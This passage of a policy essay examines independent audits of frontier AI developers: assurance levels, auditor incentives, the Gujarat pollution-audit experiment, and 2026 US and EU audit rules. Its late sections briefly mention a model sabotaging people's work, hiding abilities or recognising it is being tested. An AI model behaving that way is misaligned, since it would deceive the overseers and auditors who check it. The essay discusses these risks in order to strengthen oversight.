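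Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the models, the computing hardware and the company's decision-making, and that their conclusions expire. An auditor might review the company's safety culture once a year and each major release when it comes out, while software checks the product for changes every day. If the developer changes something the auditor's conclusion depended on, the certificate lapses until the auditor completes a new review.

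### Four levels of confidence

A three-week test and a three-year inspection can both be called an "audit". Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can judge how far to trust a result. They give only rough, very uncertain estimates of the costs.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
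| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to every model, process and decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
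| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that it followed its release procedure. The auditor does not seriously consider that the company may be lying until the two highest levels.

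Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments in the necessary tools began soon. AAL-4 is ambitious enough that they suggest using it to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

At these prices, staff time and exposure are bigger obstacles to deeper audits than money is for a large developer. Outsiders would see its research plans, training methods and mistakes.

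### The auditor's reasons to be lenient

A developer that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next year. Suppose an honest failing report would cost the auditor $5 million in lost profit. An outside body rechecks 10% of reports, always recognises a false one and imposes a penalty P. A false report then saves the auditor $5 million and costs it 0.10 · P on average, so honesty pays only if

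0.10 · P > $5 million, or P > $50 million

If the rechecks caught only half of the false reports they covered, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million. A small specialist with $10 million in assets couldn't pay that, so raising the fine would not deter it. To deter a firm of that size, the outside body would have to recheck more than half of the reports, even if it caught every false one it rechecked.

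It may be easier to reduce the $5 million in profit at stake. At a 20% margin, a $1 million audit earns $200,000, so most of that profit would come from many years of repeat business or from other services, such as consulting. A rule against selling consulting to audited clients removes part of the incentive to be lenient. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer removes most of the rest, because the auditor can no longer win future work by writing a lenient report.

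Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards for auditor independence. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before doing work that involves their former employer. Auditors should also avoid depending on one client. Other professions often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10 or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but this limit is hard to apply in an industry with so few customers. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each.

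Evaluators have started to write their own rules. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators must also be free to choose their methods, including what to measure and what counts as a failure. These rules make an evaluation more trustworthy, but they don't set a level of alignment that a model has to reach.

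Banning fees that depend on an audit's findings does not solve the larger problem, which is that auditors rely on the goodwill of the developers they audit. An auditor paid a flat fee can still expect a harsh report to end the relationship, and an unpaid auditor may fear losing access to the next model.

### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence that different incentives produce more honest audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator. The most polluting factories there had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution three times a year.

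The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew a state certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Even so, some auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about $800, but factories that reported paying anything paid about $480 on average, and some auditors sold reports for $200 to $300.

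Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Auditor's average fee | About $480, from the factory | $900, from a central fund |
| Rechecks that auditors expected | None | 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of $700 to $1,050, depending on accuracy |
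| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

Engineers from independent colleges did the rechecks. They usually arrived unannounced within a couple of weeks of the audit and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the second year they also visited factories under the old system, which made the comparison possible.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

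The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the arrival of better auditors doesn't fully explain the drop.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to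 between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. When they added the accuracy bonus in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although they didn't assign it at random. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on each other. For instance, if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the rechecks.

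Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator acted on unfavourable ones. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories that later submitted audits. An AI auditor's honest report would have less effect if nobody was able and willing to act on it.

### Rating agencies and accountants

Richer countries with stricter professional rules have had similar trouble. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay and often collect their fees from the borrower. In 2011, John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared how two teams at one agency assessed the same complex securities. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the agency's customers, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia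 compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted auditors' other services and created a board to inspect them, but companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Three former heads of the US stock market regulator had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it refused.

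Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without depending on the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the frontier companies finance a common fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start.

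Paying auditors from a common fund would stop a single developer from punishing a strict auditor. But if the industry association also chose the auditors, the auditors would still have to please the industry. In Gujarat, auditors were paid from a pool that the researchers had raised and were assigned at random.

### The laws in December 2026

Most laws on frontier AI rely on developers to describe their own safety work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives California's 2025 law, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act as examples, and contrasts them with a new Illinois law that requires outside verification.

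The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must retain an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the audit duty takes effect later.

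The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes its purpose as verifying that a developer follows its own safety framework. The act lists subjects the framework must address, including catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally, but a developer that promises less on those subjects can pass more easily. Contracts that promise only that a product will match its documentation have the same weakness.

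California chose a voluntary system of AI audits when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. A developer that wants one may pay the auditor at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

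New York's RAISE Act follows the same template as the Illinois law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the mandatory audit among the features Illinois added.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, although signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have independent evaluators test the model in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The code therefore focuses on model behavior rather than company conduct, which is the focus of the Illinois law.

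| Rule | Who is covered | Who chooses and pays the assessor | What becomes public | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The developer retains its own auditor | Audit results, with some information exempt from disclosure | Civil penalties, but no new right for victims to sue |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | The developer may hire and pay the auditor, but not by result | Criteria for auditors, who also report yearly to the state | The auditor can lose its designation |
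| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | The registry doesn't assign auditors to clients | The registry | Depends on the state's rules for auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No compulsory audit | The developer's own safety framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The developer appoints an outside evaluator | Summaries of safety documents, where necessary | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover |

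The Illinois act (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026) sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing their findings, the parts most likely to help customers. None of these rules includes the central features of the Gujarat experiment, in which factories could not choose or pay their auditors.

### Legal protection for certified developers

A law can also reward developers who pass an audit by protecting them in court. An early version of SB 813 might have protected developers of certified models in this way, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). BillTrack50 describes a bill with the same design that creates a "rebuttable presumption of reasonable care", which means a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise.

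The effect of such protection depends on how demanding the audit is. In the running example, a developer that bears half the harm, entirely through lawsuits, spends $161 million on alignment work. It has a 2% chance of an accident each year and a total expected cost of $261 million. Suppose a certificate would end its liability completely.

- If the auditor demands only $69 million of alignment work, the developer does that much and stops. The accident probability rises to 5%.
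- If the auditor demands $230 million, the developer still saves $31 million by complying, and the accident probability falls to 1%.
- If the auditor demands more than $261 million, the developer does better without the certificate and keeps spending $161 million.

Legal protection for audited developers is most dangerous when auditors compete for customers by demanding less of them. The final version of SB 813 is more cautious, making an audit under one of its standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A court can give weight to a thorough audit and ignore a superficial one, but developers who pay for an audit get less legal certainty.

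### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September agreed to four layers of control. According to National Law Review, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should also check the monitoring, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

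The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or what happens after a bad result, and it doesn't require companies to publish anything. If customers never see an audit's result, a careful developer can't charge more for passing. In the example at the start of this section, the customer's offer would stay at $500,000.

On 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

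- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for stopping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls.
- By the same day, each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The companies have four weeks to find auditors and are to hire them up to a month before the minimum standards are due. An experienced auditor hired this early could help a company write better standards, but it would later be judging its own work. The dates are also too close for a deep audit. An AAL-1 assessment takes several weeks, so a board that met in January might have little to review beyond the company's plans.

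The accord may matter more as a draft for later laws, since it suggests that legislators might eventually turn its steps into regulations. A public promise to hire an auditor is also easy to check. The eight states suing OpenAI have already cited an unfulfilled safety promise against it, so breaking a promise to hire an auditor might also be used against a company in court.

### Evaluators inside the company

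Some recent arrangements give outsiders more access than a customer has. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that one of its own models would sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. In such a review, the developer writes its argument that a model is safe, and the outsider looks for gaps. This helps alignment because the reviewer can object to the reasoning even where no decisive test exists. But the company still chooses which model to write about and which evidence to show.

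Evaluators can also find safety problems that developers then fix before a model's release, as British and American government institutes have done. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient, although each may hesitate to embarrass a company that will soon be testing its models in return.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would go further by working inside a developer for long periods. They could follow a training run as it happened and see models that the company never sells. Their access would resemble the continuous access of AAL-3, which would also require several accredited auditors who are paid by someone other than the developer and have authority to examine any decision.

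For evaluators who work inside an AI company, the terms of their access matter more than their presence in the building. Evaluators have less power if they need the company's permission to publish or if it can send them away for asking an awkward question. The US nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants, pays them itself and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Evaluators invited by a developer have no such outside authority behind them.

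### Too few auditors

Auditors of frontier AI need to understand machine learning, computer security and how companies make decisions, and some also need to know about biology or nuclear weapons. Most people with the technical skills work for the developers or used to, and many own shares in them. Banning them all would leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose letting such people do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings and work under a lead auditor who owns no shares.

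Accounting firms and security companies could supply many of the other skills by working with specialist evaluators. Governments are also trying to standardize the work. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI.

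A sudden legal requirement could worsen the shortage. Developers would compete for the same few experts, and new firms might enter the market by offering quick, cheap reports, as some did in Gujarat. But firms have little reason to train auditors until someone has to hire them. They have time to prepare before the Illinois duty begins, but almost none before the accord's December deadline.

### Secrets

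Developers have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor who works for several rivals could carry ideas between them, and a stolen copy of a model would run without the company's safeguards. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Companies in other industries manage similar risks when they consider a merger. They let a small team examine confidential records in a closed environment and keep that team away from business decisions. Developers could have auditors work on monitored computers on company premises. Software can also let an evaluator run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which builds such software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

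Auditors also need to keep some information secret. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. For the same reason, an auditor can't publish everything about its methods, but it can publish the scope of its work, the level of confidence, its conclusions and what information the company refused to share. If the company had no good reason to refuse, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do.

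The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) accepts that outsiders can add independence and expertise, but recommends assessments "where appropriate". If each developer decides when an assessment is appropriate, it can avoid the ones most likely to go badly.

### No agreed measure of alignment

Even an honest, well-paid auditor with full access would have to decide what to measure, because there are no agreed detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Participants in a discussion reported by the AI Security Institute pointed out that evaluations such as public benchmarks don't always measure risk.

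A test of an AI model is also harder to repeat than a test of a chimney. The same model can respond differently to the same request, and its developer may update it the following week. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom's newsletter, argues that evaluators have to test continuously, partly because of this. Fathom supported SB 813 and has an interest in the market for evaluation, but the technical point is sound.

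At AAL-2 and above, auditors would examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, in case it is hiding an ability or has recognised that it is being tested. The methods for examining internal workings are immature, and rechecks can't make up for that. In Gujarat, a second engineer could expose a false reading because both engineers used reliable instruments, but two auditors who run the same flawed test on a model will agree even if the result is wrong.

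For now, audits are most useful for checking claims that have a clear answer. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept its logs, gave its safety team the computing power it announced and fixed the faults it found. These checks make it harder to charge for work that nobody did. It is harder for an auditor to judge whether the work was enough, because alignment has no numerical standard like the legal limit for Gujarat's factories, which was 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke.
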